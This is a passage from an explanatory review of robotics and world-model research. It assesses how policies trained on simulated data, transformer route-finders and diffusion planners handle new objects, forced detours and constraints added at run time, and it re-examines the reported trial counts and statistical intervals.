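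"Synthetic data alone" describes only the robot data. MolmoBot starts from Molmo2-4B, a model already trained on a large collection of images and text, and robot training left its image-processing part unchanged. Although MolmoBot was trained on no recordings of a real robot, Molmo2-4B had presumably processed many pictures of real mugs and bananas.

### The test on real tables

Ai2 tested the policies in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. Each policy attempted ten tasks per room, three times each, for a total of 120 trials. The office was at a second institution in a different location, and the objects in the bedroom lay on a bed. According to the project page for Ai2's *MolmoB0T*, the trials used three physical robots. A policy had one minute per trial, and a dangerous collision counted as a failure.

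Two of the policies tested, π0-DROID and π0.5-DROID, come from the company Physical Intelligence. Both learned from more than 10,000 hours of real-world data and then from DROID, a public collection of recordings made with the same type of arm.

| Policy | Robot data | Successes (of 120) | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 95 | 79.2% | 71–85% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulated | 56 | 46.7% | 38–56% |
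| π0.5-DROID | Real | 47 | 39.2% | 31–48% |
| π0-DROID | Real | 11 | 9.2% | 5–16% |

The intervals come from applying the Wilson formula to the published counts, which treats all 120 trials as independent. Three attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, so the uncertainty about how a policy would do on other tasks is larger than the intervals suggest.

MolmoBot and π0-DROID differ in both their networks and their training data, so comparing their scores can't separate the effects of the two. To separate them, Ai2 built MolmoBot-Pi0, which uses the same network design and code as π0 but learned only from MolmoBot's simulated demonstrations. Because MolmoBot-Pi0 and π0-DROID share a network design, the 37.5-percentage-point gap between them must come from training, most plausibly from the data. The 32.5-point gap between MolmoBot-Pi0 and MolmoBot, which learned from the same simulated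 dataset, comes mainly from the network.

The two datasets also differ in the tasks and camera positions they cover. DROID covers 86 kinds of task and MolmoBot's dataset covers eight, mostly picking things up and putting them down, so MolmoBot-Pi0 had practised little except what the test required. Most DROID recordings show the arm from over its shoulder, while three of the four test rooms used other camera positions. In the kitchen, where the camera was at the shoulder, π0.5-DROID succeeded in 19 of 30 trials, compared with 16 for MolmoBot-Pi0 and 21 for MolmoBot. *MolmoB0T* concludes that its policies remain comfortably ahead with the camera in that position, which is true in simulation but is not shown by a lead of two trials in the real kitchen. The comparison does show that simulated demonstrations can replace real ones for this task.

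It is less clear which kind of variety helped. Ai2 trained more policies only to pick up objects and tested each in 30 real trials. Increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 improved the results. With the number fixed at 50,000, adding more kinds of object helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real robot, and adding more simulated homes had little effect in either setting. The result for homes doesn't fit the original hypothesis well, although each simulated home has several rooms, so even the smallest set contained many backgrounds.

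None of the 40 tasks blocked or forbade the usual movement. The cluttered surfaces came closest, because extra objects leave the gripper less room. MolmoBot failed all six trials on the cluttered kitchen table and succeeded in all six on the cluttered bed. It is unclear from the counts whether the clutter obstructed the arm or led it to the wrong object.

Ai2 also tested a door-opening policy on a wheeled robot with two arms. In nine trials on three real doors, the robot grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice. Hardware faults occurred in five of the trials. Two of the doors had handles on the right, which was rare in training, and the robot grasped those handles only once in six attempts. Its base hit something in two of those attempts, and an arm reached its joint limits in another. The third door had a more common handle position, and the robot grasped that handle every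 time.

### A policy that also predicts images

A world-action model is a single network that predicts both a robot's next actions and the camera images that will follow them. It could help with new constraints, since a robot that can predict a movement's result could reject the movement before making it. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 800 simulated demonstrations for each of four tasks. The network began as a general video-generation model.

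In ten trials per task on a real arm, the policy trained only on synthetic data lifted a banana five times, lifted a brick five times, opened a drawer twice and put a strawberry into a bowl twice. It succeeded in 14 of 40 trials, or 35% (95% interval 22 to 50%). A different kind of policy, trained on 50 real demonstrations per task, succeeded in 10 of 40. Wang and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the two designs, and with so few trials the intervals overlap anyway.

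The real arm was tested on the same four tasks used in training, so the main change was the move to the real world. The robot also lifted a bottle that was absent from training, but Wang and colleagues do not say how many times it tried. They compared predicted images with real ones at several stages of a task and found that the two matched well. They report no test in which the robot used a prediction to avoid a movement that a new rule prohibited, which is the ability that would matter for planning.

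### What a new object leaves unchanged

A test with new objects puts a robot arm in a new scene and checks whether the movement its policy chooses reaches the goal. A test with a new constraint can keep the same scene, but it rules out that movement and requires a different one. A policy could choose a correct movement in every unconstrained scene and still be unable to produce an alternative.

In one bedroom task, MolmoBot put a pill bottle on a yellow towel in all three trials. If a new rule forbade lifting the bottle, the robot could still push it across the bed, but every pick-and-place demonstration MolmoBot learned from lifts the object. It would also be hard to tell MolmoBot about the rule. Training varied the wording of its instructions, but the instructions in the real-world test only name an object and a destination, and nothing suggests that training ever paired a prohibition with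 a change of movement. Retrying is a good response to a slipped grasp, but it would not help much here because the repeated sequence still includes the lift.

A policy may score well on familiar tasks without responding to where objects are. In *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution*, Magassouba (2026) compared five policies in simulation, giving each the exact position of every object. On the standard tasks, they succeeded in 89 to 99% of episodes. When objects traded places, four of the policies succeeded in only 0.3 to 28%, apparently because they had learned movements that depended on the usual layout. The fifth, Magassouba's own, represents everything relative to the robot's hand and still succeeded 75% of the time. Trained only in simulation, it also put a bowl on a plate in 21 of 24 trials on real arms, with the objects in new arrangements.

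Trading places adds no constraint, because the old type of movement still works from the new positions. Another of Magassouba's tests comes closer to adding one, because the policies had to put a bowl into a basket after training that included both objects but never together. The basket's rim blocks a low path. Magassouba's policy raised the bowl over the rim and succeeded in every trial, while the other four always failed. The policy therefore handled a constraint in an unfamiliar combination, but it had probably carried other objects over the same rim in training, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle new kinds of obstacles.

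### Building the simulator after seeing the scene

A robot can also train after it has seen the scene. In *ZeroBot* (Kapelyukh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the robot starts with no policy. It scans the fixed surroundings, such as shelves. A person then places an object there, clicks on it in a camera image and specifies where it should end up. From that single image, a pre-trained model generates the object's three-dimensional shape, including the side the camera can't see, in about ten seconds. A depth measurement sets the shape's scale.

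The shape and the scanned surroundings go into a simulator, where 256 copies of the robot practise by reinforcement learning. To save time, each attempt starts with the gripper already touching the object. The program samples possible contact positions and discards those in which the gripper would collide with something. From the N positions that remain, it picks position s with probability

p(s) = (1 − K) · e^(V(s)/T) / Σ e^(V(sᵢ)/T) + K/N

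V(s) is the learned estimate of how well an attempt starting from s will go, and the sum covers all N positions. T sets how strongly the program favours high estimates, and K is the share of choices it makes at random. Training stops once the policy succeeds often enough in simulation, or after 400 seconds. The real robot then moves to the contact position with the highest estimate and runs the policy from there.

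Kapelyukh and colleagues ran each of six tasks ten times, with a new shape and a new policy every time. The robot succeeded in 87% of the runs (95% interval 76 to 93%), after an average of 119 seconds of training.

In two of the tasks, a constraint limits how the robot can grasp the object. In one, the robot has to pull a bottle from a cluttered shelf where most grasps would cause a collision. In the other, a book lies on a box in a position that allows no grasp, so the robot must first push it partway over the edge without making it fall. The developers had specified that the first contact must be a push and the second a grasp, so the robot did not discover this two-step plan itself. It learned where to push and how far.

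These constraints were new to the robot, but its training included them because it took place inside a copy of the constrained scene. Unlike the training data in the flood example, the scan supplies the missing information before learning begins, so the policy doesn't need to extend what it learned elsewhere. However, the simulator must contain the constraint, or the policy will practise plans that the real scene rules out. Kapelyukh and colleagues demonstrated this with a version that modelled only the visible side of each object. In two of the tasks, its robot often collided with the real object while attempting a grasp that had worked in simulation.

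A camera can capture a shelf but not a rule against touching the bottle next to the target, so someone would have to add that rule to the simulator by hand. Kapelyukh and colleagues give every simulated object the same mass and assume that the surroundings stay still. If an obstacle moves, the robot needs another scan and roughly two more minutes of training from scratch, because no policy carries over.

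*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a scene from one video, then generates variants with other objects, layouts and tasks, so that the policy also learns about situations similar to the one in the video. On real robots, object variants raised success by an average of 17%, layout variants by 21% and task variants by 40%. The success rate reached 29% on real tasks left out of training. By design, each variant preserves what the original objects can be used for. A mug may change shape but still works as a mug, so these variants would not prepare a policy for a drawer that has jammed shut.

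### Simulated experience for a general-purpose model

In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, He, Xie and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control a wheeled robot with two arms, without training a robot policy or changing the model's weights. Astra received camera images and joint angles and wrote programs to move the robot. The task was to find and press an elevator call button in a real lobby. Only the robot-specific material came from simulation, since Astra itself had learned from a vast amount of other data.

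The study ran three trials in each of three conditions, all from the same starting place. Astra took an average of 740 seconds to touch the button with only the basic controls, 348 seconds with the simulator's files describing the robot's geometry, and 371 seconds with a record of one successful simulated attempt, including images, commands and joint positions. In three further trials, Astra used a record from the real lobby instead.

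All 12 trials ended with the robot touching the right button, but three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The timings are slightly more informative. Every trial with simulated material was faster than every trial without it. If the material made no difference, there would still have been a 1 in 20 chance of seeing that pattern in each of the two conditions.

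In earlier simulated trials, a written description of the robot's body did not make Astra faster, but files with exact measurements cut the time by more than half. Astra used the files to calculate arm positions. It copied a working arm position from the record, and in one real trial it changed that position about 40 seconds later as new images came in. The record also misled Astra in two trials, where the robot moved left before having to correct to the right, apparently because Astra was following the simulated route.

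The scene and goal changed in the real lobby, which had a different layout and a target "down" button on the opposite side from the simulation's "up" button. The instructions also set limits, including a ban on pressing the button on the robot's starting side, but these were the same in every condition, so the study can't show whether they hurt performance or changed any plan. The real button was also stiffer than expected. The instructions required the robot to push the button in, not just touch it, so a robot planning around the stiffness would have needed a way to press harder, perhaps by driving its base forward. However, the operator accepted a touch as success.

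## Route-finding models and forced detours

Most of the tests on robot arms let the robot finish the kind of movement it had learned. A harder test forces a system off course partway through its plan, so that it has to change the rest. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ran such a test on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These networks gave driving directions in Manhattan and had learned the city from lists of turns, without a map. They gave valid routes almost every time when left alone, but less often when the researchers overruled their turns.

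### Directions without a map

The data came from taxi trips in early 2014. The researchers took only the pickup and drop-off points, matched them to a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, and generated the routes themselves. Each training example lists a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. There were three datasets:

- Shortest paths: the shortest route for each taxi trip (2.9 million routes).
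- Noisy shortest paths: the shortest route after adding random delays to the streets, as traffic would (31 million).
- Random walks: a random legal turn at every intersection, with the place where the walk happened to stop serving as the destination (91 million).

The researchers trained a separate model on each dataset and tested it on pairs of start and destination absent from its training data. Between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid, meaning they followed real streets and ended in the right place. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. The model trained on random walks was not trained to find efficient routes, but this does not affect its score on the detour test, which measures only whether a route is valid.

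### What a detour was

At each turn, with a fixed probability, the experimenters replaced the model's choice with another legal turn. In the "random" version, they picked the replacement at random. In the "adversarial" version, they used the legal turn that the model had ranked lowest. The model then had to continue from there, with the replacement recorded in its trip history as if it were the model's own choice. The experimenters made sure that a valid route of under 100 steps always remained.

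| Training routes | Substitute turn | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths | Lowest-ranked | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Lowest-ranked | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
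| Random walks | Lowest-ranked | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest-path model's results in the 1% column are worse than they look. Its trips average about 38 turns, so at 1% per turn, roughly two-thirds of them (0.99^38 ≈ 0.68) would have no detour. The model completed 69% of trips with random substitutes and 66% with the lowest-ranked ones, so it seems to have failed on nearly every trip in which the experimenters changed even one turn. This estimate is rough, since the standard error is 5 percentage points. At the 10% rate, only about 2% of trips would have no detour, but the model completed 6 to 8%, so it did sometimes recover, unless the substitutes on those extra trips happened to be the turns it had already chosen.

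In the published experiment every street stayed open, although MIT's news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* quotes Vafa as saying that accuracy drops to 67% "if we close just 1 percent of the possible streets". A model turned away from a street could circle the block and use it a minute later, whereas a driver facing a real closure has to keep avoiding the street. The experiment measures whether a model can recover from an unexpected position. Planning around a closure also requires learning that the street is closed and leaving it out of every later plan.

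The random-walk model's advantage probably comes from what its training data covered. Trips in shortest-path data contain no wrong turns, so replacing a single turn produces a history unlike anything in training. Random walks consist largely of wrong turns, so a trip with half its turns replaced still looks much like a training example. The random-walk model was also larger than the shortest-path model (1.5 billion parameters against 89 million) and had far more data. But the noisy-path model, which was as large as the random-walk model and had more than ten times as many routes as the shortest-path model, did no better than the shortest-path model. Size and data quantity alone are therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

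A planner can need a great deal of random experience to learn a map. In *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026), a planner that learned from random walks through the largest maze succeeded on 1% of tasks after 100,000 steps, 49% after a million and 76% after four million. Even the shortest walk visited each cell about 73 times, so the planner needed many more visits after it had covered the whole maze.

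### Two tests of coherence

A common test of whether a network has learned the rules of its domain is whether its next move is legal. All three taxi models score almost 100% on this test. Vafa and colleagues show why it is weak with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns seldom fill up.

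The researchers based better tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. The theorem guarantees that any two distinct states of a system with finitely many states have some continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other, though the difference may take several steps to appear. In the taxi setting, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

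The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations from a given place regardless of how the car got there. The experimenters choose a state and two different series of turns that lead to it. They sample 30 continuations in which the model assigns every turn a probability above 1% after the first series, then check whether each continuation also meets that threshold after the second. A single mismatch counts as a failure.

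The distinction test checks whether the model distinguishes between different places. The experimenters choose two states and look for continuations that are legal from one but not the other. Recall is the share of these differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of differences in the model's output that are real.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
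|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

These scores are harder to interpret than the detour results. A model trained only on shortest paths should give a low probability to a legal but roundabout turn, and the tests then treat the model as having ruled that turn out. The results also depend on the 1% threshold. Lowering it to one in a million raises the random-walk model's compression score to 99% but lowers its distinction recall to 11%. No tested threshold gave any model high scores on every measure.

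Vafa and colleagues attribute the models' fragility under detours to incoherent maps, and the ranking of the models fits that explanation. But the random-walk model still completed 97% of trips when the experimenters replaced half its turns at random, even though it failed half of the compression tests. Those tests check whether a model treats different routes to the same place as equivalent. This ability seems to matter less for recovery than telling different places apart.

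The same contrast appeared in the board game Othello. One network had learned from championship games and another from synthetic games. Both played legally without interference. When the experimenters replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship network produced a fully legal game only 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the synthetic-game network. Expert players avoid bad positions, so their games give a network little practice in getting out of them.

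### The reconstructed street map

Vafa and colleagues made the errors visible by drawing the map that each model's directions implied. They placed the intersections at their real locations, generated 6,400 trips between random pairs of them, and traced each trip turn by turn. Their program drew the real street if a direction matched one. Otherwise, it added a new street in the stated direction and chose the end point that allowed the most of the following turns to be valid. It allowed at most one street per direction from each intersection and limited the length of invented streets.

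The random-walk model's map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. To test whether random errors could explain this, the researchers also corrupted correct routes at the model's own error rate and drew a map from those. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan. The model's mistakes therefore differed from occasional transcription errors in an otherwise accurate map.

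The random pairs differed from the training data, since taxi trips cluster in certain parts of the city. Even without detours, the share of valid routes on these pairs fell from above 95% to between 65% and 80%. The drawings show what the models' output implies under those conditions, not anything stored inside the networks.

### New maps and longer routes

A forced turn puts the car somewhere unexpected and usually makes the trip longer. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested small transformers separately on new maps and on longer routes, using artificial maps.

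The maps are grids with many of the connections blocked. The model first learned from 10 million random walks over all the maps. After this stage it always moved along open connections, but it never produced a shortest path. It then learned from shortest paths of up to 20 steps on one map of 2,000 points. The "unseen" test maps were unseen only in this second stage, because the random walks had already shown which of their connections were blocked. The model had to output the whole route at once, as a series of compass directions, without writing out any reasoning.

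On the other maps, the strongest model found a true shortest path for more than 90% of routes within the trained length. Even when the second stage used only a fifth of the available training examples, the average success rate on three test maps was 94%. For a fixed number of training examples, success was higher with many different pairs of start and destination than with several routes for the same pair. In a comparison using few examples, one route per pair gave 94% success and 32 routes per pair gave 82%. The examples also had to cover enough of the training map. When they included only 4% of its points, success stayed below 30% however many ways the researchers paired those points.

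Tong and colleagues suggest that the model learned a rule it could reuse anywhere, such as moving to the neighbouring point that is closer to the destination. To look for evidence, they trained a small separate network to predict the remaining distance, sorted into ten classes, from the model's internal activity. On a map it had not trained on, this network picked the right class up to 86% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The model's internal activity therefore contains information about the remaining distance, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses this information to choose its moves.

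Success fell to 77% on routes of 21 to 30 steps and 53% on routes of 31 to 40, possibly because longer routes contain more places to go wrong. To check this, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two parts, each within the trained length, and had the model solve them separately.

| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts correct when solved separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, given that both parts were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

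The first row falls only slightly with length, so difficult stretches explain little of the decline. The second row accounts for most of it. In these cases, the model can solve each part but fails to produce them as one route. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability, meaning that a learned rule becomes unreliable when the model applies it too many times in a row. The term describes the failure but does little to explain it. Long outputs were not new to the model, since the first stage of training contained walks much longer than 20 steps. The model's estimate of remaining distance may break down for distances it never had to estimate in the second stage, but the experiments leave this open.

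Reinforcement learning did not raise the ceiling, and generating ten routes and keeping the shortest improved scores without stopping the decline. When slightly longer routes, of 32 or 34 steps, made up about 1% of the training data, success on 30-step routes rose to almost 90%. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped much less, even at 12% of the data, and routes of 80 steps made the results worse.

In a sample of failures on routes of 41 to 50 steps, the model stopped short of the destination in 49%, took a valid but longer route in 45% and tried to pass through a wall in only 6%. But those walls had been in its training data from the start. The model would have no information about a wall added after training, and the way around it would often be longer, which would make failure more likely. Tong and colleagues deliberately excluded models that write out intermediate steps, so their results don't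 show whether such models would have the same trouble with long routes.

### Planetary orbits and the law behind them

A network might have an incoherent map of Manhattan simply because the streets are irregular and there are thousands of them to learn. That explanation doesn't apply to planetary motion, which follows a single short law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a long series of positions of a sun and up to ten planets. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999.

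Johannes Kepler could accurately forecast planetary positions without knowing the law of gravitation, because he described the orbits as ellipses and worked from their geometry. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's account also applies to problems that Kepler's does not, such as calculating the force itself. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had acquired Kepler's kind of knowledge or Newton's.

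The inductive bias probe tests how a trained network generalises from very little new data. The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the target was a simple function of the planets' true state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They then trained a separate copy of the network further on each dataset. A network that organises its data by physical state should make similar predictions for similar states, but the transformer often gave different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state and similar predictions for orbits in very different ones.

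In a more direct test, the researchers trained the network to output gravitational forces. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for five samples of solar systems. The search found a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true state gave the correct law every time.

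One reasonable objection is that the network can't be expected to work out a force that depends on a planet's mass, because the planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass when the sun is far heavier and the planets don't affect one another. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known force values from each test system in the further training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, where both visibly move, and the recovered formula was still wrong. The network may still contain something like the law, and further training on a new task may fail to draw on it, but the result would be much the same for someone who wants to use the network under new conditions.

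When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, the reconstructed boards often contained errors, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. This suggests that networks trained to predict the next move had kept enough information about the board to do so. The taxi models may likewise have kept enough information about Manhattan to continue a normal trip.

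Storing one general relation instead of many local ones can greatly improve predictions about unfamiliar routes. *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) compares types of memory on tasks that include predicting whether a route is passable. For a transition between places that was missing from all training episodes, the paper reports 90% accuracy for a shared memory that pools evidence from different locations, about the best that the task's randomness allowed. Memories tied to particular positions or episodes reached about 57%. The missing transition followed the same relation as the others, so the shared memory succeeded on a new instance of a familiar kind.

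### What robust agents must have learned

Two theorems connect competence with world models, and at first seem to conflict with the taxi result. The first, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), applies to an agent whose reward depends on its decision and on several variables linked by cause and effect. A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and how strongly. A change in conditions is an intervention that alters how some of the variables get their values. The agent's regret is the difference between the best achievable average reward under the changed conditions and the reward it gets.

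Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret is small under a large enough set of such changes, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximately correct causal model of the variables that matter to its reward. With zero regret, the model is exact. The proof uses the points at which the agent's choice changes as conditions vary. For example, the traveller facing a possible closure should switch routes when the chance of closure passes one-third. An observer who saw only the switch could infer that the loss from running into the barrier is twice the gain from an open road.

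The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the conditions, since otherwise a fixed choice would do well without any model. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its reward, as when a doctor's diagnosis doesn't alter the disease. This excludes driving, where every turn changes the car's position. Finally, the agent has a separate policy for each change, so the theorem assumes the agent already knows what changed.

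*General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) covers sequences of actions, so it comes closer to navigation. It assumes that the environment is fully visible, has finitely many states and fixed rules, and has a route from every state to every other. It also assumes that the agent's chance of success is close to the best possible for every multi-step goal up to a given length.

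To recover the environment's rules from such an agent, an observer must choose its goals carefully. Suppose an attempt to merge into a lane works with some unknown probability. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals for 100 attempts, either at most k successes or more than k. A competent agent picks the likelier one. The observer raises k until the agent's choice changes, which gives an estimate of the probability. Longer goals allow finer estimates. An agent competent only at single-step goals need not contain a model of the environment's rules.

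In both theorems, the world model is something an observer can reconstruct from behaviour. This is a broad use of the term, though *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* also notes that one can view even a policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing a world model.

The taxi result doesn't contradict the theorems because the shortest-path models don't meet their conditions. Those models did well on average on trips like the ones in their training data, but they did worse between random pairs of intersections and usually failed after one forced turn. The second theorem requires near-optimal performance on every goal up to a certain length. It implies that a network without an accurate model of the streets must fail at some of those goals, as the shortest-path models did. The random-walk model coped with many more situations and also told places apart almost perfectly,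 which is the direction the theorems would suggest.

Both theorems also assume that an agent is already competent and establish what it must have learned. They provide no method for making an agent competent under a constraint absent from its training. An agent could meet the first theorem's conditions for every change in a large set and still fail when a bridge closes, if the set did not include closures.

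## Motion planners given a new constraint at run time

Some robot planners are given the full constraint before they move, whereas the taxi models were not told about detours in advance. The constraint is a formula or program that can score any proposed movement. These planners were trained on recordings of successful movements, none of which involved the new obstacle or prohibition. Many recent planners of this kind are diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators.

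### Turning noise into a plan

To train a diffusion planner, a program takes a recorded trajectory (a series of states and actions), adds random noise to it and has the network estimate the noise. After enough practice, the network can start from pure noise and remove it little by little until a plausible trajectory remains. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, built a planner called Diffuser on this principle. It works as follows:

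1. The program fills a table with random numbers. Each column represents one moment of the plan, and the rows hold the robot's state and action at that moment.
2. The network estimates the noise in the whole table and produces a slightly cleaner version.
3. The program shifts this version in the direction that better satisfies the constraint, then adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
4. It overwrites the first column with the robot's actual state. If the goal is a fixed place, it overwrites the last column too.
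5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the noise is gone. The robot then carries out the first action and plans again, or follows the whole plan.

The network refines every moment of the plan together, which lets a distant goal influence the first action. Each refinement compares only neighbouring moments, so the network can join pieces of different recordings. After training only on straight paths, Diffuser could produce V-shaped ones by joining two straight paths where they crossed.

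Janner and colleagues express the effect of a constraint in one formula:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) × h(τ)

The adjusted probability of a trajectory τ is p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ)h(τ), where p(τ) is the probability that the trained network would generate τ and h(τ) scores how well τ satisfies the constraint. If h is 1 for allowed trajectories and 0 for forbidden ones, the forbidden ones get zero probability and the probabilities of the rest are scaled up. A new constraint requires no retraining because the user supplies h separately from the network.

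### Steering, projection and composition

Sampling exactly from the adjusted distribution is usually impractical, so planners approximate it. Diffuser uses the gradient, the direction in which a score rises fastest. If μ is the cleaner trajectory from step 2, the program draws the next version from a normal distribution centred on

μ + αΣ∇J(μ)

where J is the logarithm of h, α sets the strength of the steering and Σ is the variance of the noise at that step. A strict ban gives this method little to work with, because a score that is 0 everywhere inside an obstacle doesn't indicate which way is out. Programmers therefore use a smooth penalty, such as one that grows with depth inside the obstacle. The plan may still accept a small violation in exchange for a more probable trajectory. Steering can also repair one part of a plan at the expense of the rest. *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for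 Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026) warns that local corrections may not add up to a coherent sequence that avoids the obstacle and still makes progress towards the goal.

Projection replaces a trajectory with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint, typically after every refinement step. This enforces the constraint strictly, but the nearest allowed trajectory may be unlike any the network learned from. *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025) gives an example in which a constraint leaves two separate allowed regions and only one overlaps the training data. A projection that ignores the data can move the trajectory into the other region.

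Composition combines constraints that a system has learned separately. If each constraint has a score of the form h = e^(−E), where E is its energy, multiplying the scores is the same as adding the energies. A planner can then look for a solution with low total energy, even if no training example involved that set of constraints.

### Early experiments, 2022 and 2023

Janner and colleagues trained one Diffuser on 10,000 demonstrations of a robot arm stacking blocks, then changed only h, the function that guides its plans, between tasks. Diffuser scored 58.7 out of 100 for building any tower, 45.6 for stacking the blocks in a specified order and 58.9 for matching a requested arrangement. Two reinforcement-learning methods that learned from fixed data scored 0 on the last two tasks. One trained network could therefore serve several goals, though the goals were new outcomes to reach and none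 prohibited familiar movements.

The next step was to combine constraints. Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, labelled each training trajectory with one constraint and hid the label a quarter of the time. Their network, Decision Diffuser, therefore learned to estimate noise both with and without each constraint. To impose several constraints at once, the program adds up the differences:

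noise estimate = ε(none) + ω Σ [ε(constraint i) − ε(none)]

Each ε is the network's estimate under the condition in brackets, and ω sets the strength of the conditioning. In one test, the robot had to stop in the ring between two concentric circles. Some training trajectories were labelled "ends within 1 unit of the centre" and others "ends at least 0.7 units away". When Ajay and colleagues requested both, 91.3% of the generated trajectories ended in the ring.

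Decision Diffuser was also tested on block stacking. Each of its 10,000 demonstrations was labeled with a single constraint, that one block was above another. The test combined constraints to specify the order of three blocks. Decision Diffuser succeeded 60.3% of the time when building a tower and 67.2% when rearranging blocks, about the same as with a single constraint (58.0% and 62.7%).

The training data probably already contained behaviour that satisfied the combined requests, although the combinations themselves were new. The ring covers 51% of the larger circle's area, so if the first group's end points were spread evenly, about half of them already lay in it. Similarly, a demonstration that stacks four blocks puts every pair in some order, even if its label doesn't mention that pair. Composition found the overlap between familiar sets of trajectories. Ajay and colleagues report that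 the network produced incoherent movements when no trajectory could satisfy all the constraints.

Yang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Diffusion-Based Continuous Constraint Solvers*, trained a separate noise estimator for each type of constraint, such as "inside the box", "close to" or "not touching", and summed the estimates to choose where to place objects. A conventional motion planner then finds the arm's path. After training on packing problems with three to five objects, the system solved 60 to 80% of the hardest ones, apparently those with six objects, within ten samples. These results cover larger combinations of constraints than the training data contained, but a new type of constraint would need its own training examples.

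More recently, *Rapid and Safe Trajectory Planning over Diverse Scenes through Diffusion Composition* (2025) applied a learned energy to moving obstacles in unfamiliar simulated environments. Planning failed in 0.57% of cases and took 0.21 seconds on average. The planner also uses a separate safety filter, so its safety does not depend on the learned energy alone.

### Obstacles added after training

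In the clearest current tests, researchers add obstacles to a scene that the network learned without them. Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, object to projecting every noisy intermediate version of the plan onto the constraint, because the constraint applies only to the finished plan and enforcing it earlier distorts what the network learned. At each step, their method has the network predict the finished trajectory, finds a nearby trajectory that satisfies the constraint, and shifts the noisy version by a scaled-down copy of the difference between the two.

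The method was tested by guiding a simulated ball through a maze with extra obstacles, with 100 runs per method in each of two layouts. The table also includes SafeDiffuser, which builds safety conditions into the denoising process. The score measures task reward separately from safety.

| Method | Success, broad layout | Score | Success, narrow layout | Score | Time, broad / narrow (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
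| Diffuser, constraint ignored | 0% | 1.60 | 0% | 1.60 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Gradient steering | 4% | 1.59 | 0% | 1.62 | 3.6 / 3.6 |
| Projection | 22% | 1.12 | 78% | 0.16 | 46 / 113 |
| SafeDiffuser | 4% | 1.19 | 0% | 0.74 | 149 / 510 |
| DiRecT | 97% | 1.50 | 94% | 1.62 | 18 / 98 |

Gradient steering kept almost all of the reward but nearly always broke the constraint. Projection met the constraint 78% of the time in the narrow layout, but its low score suggests that many runs avoided the obstacles without getting far towards the goal. DiRecT did well on both measures, though its planning time of 98 seconds would rule it out for a robot that has to react to moving people.

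*MOSAIC* (Bodmer, Rickenbach et al., 2026) searches over the random numbers used by a diffusion model, without using gradients. For a given scene, the model's output depends only on the random numbers it starts with and those it adds along the way. MOSAIC draws many sets of these numbers, runs the unchanged network on each set to produce a finished trajectory, and scores the results. It gives a trajectory with cost C a weight proportional to e^(−C/λ), where λ controls how strongly it favours low costs, with a correction for how it drew the sample. It then draws the next batch near the better candidates. It keeps different types of solution in separate groups, because averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right can give a path straight through it.

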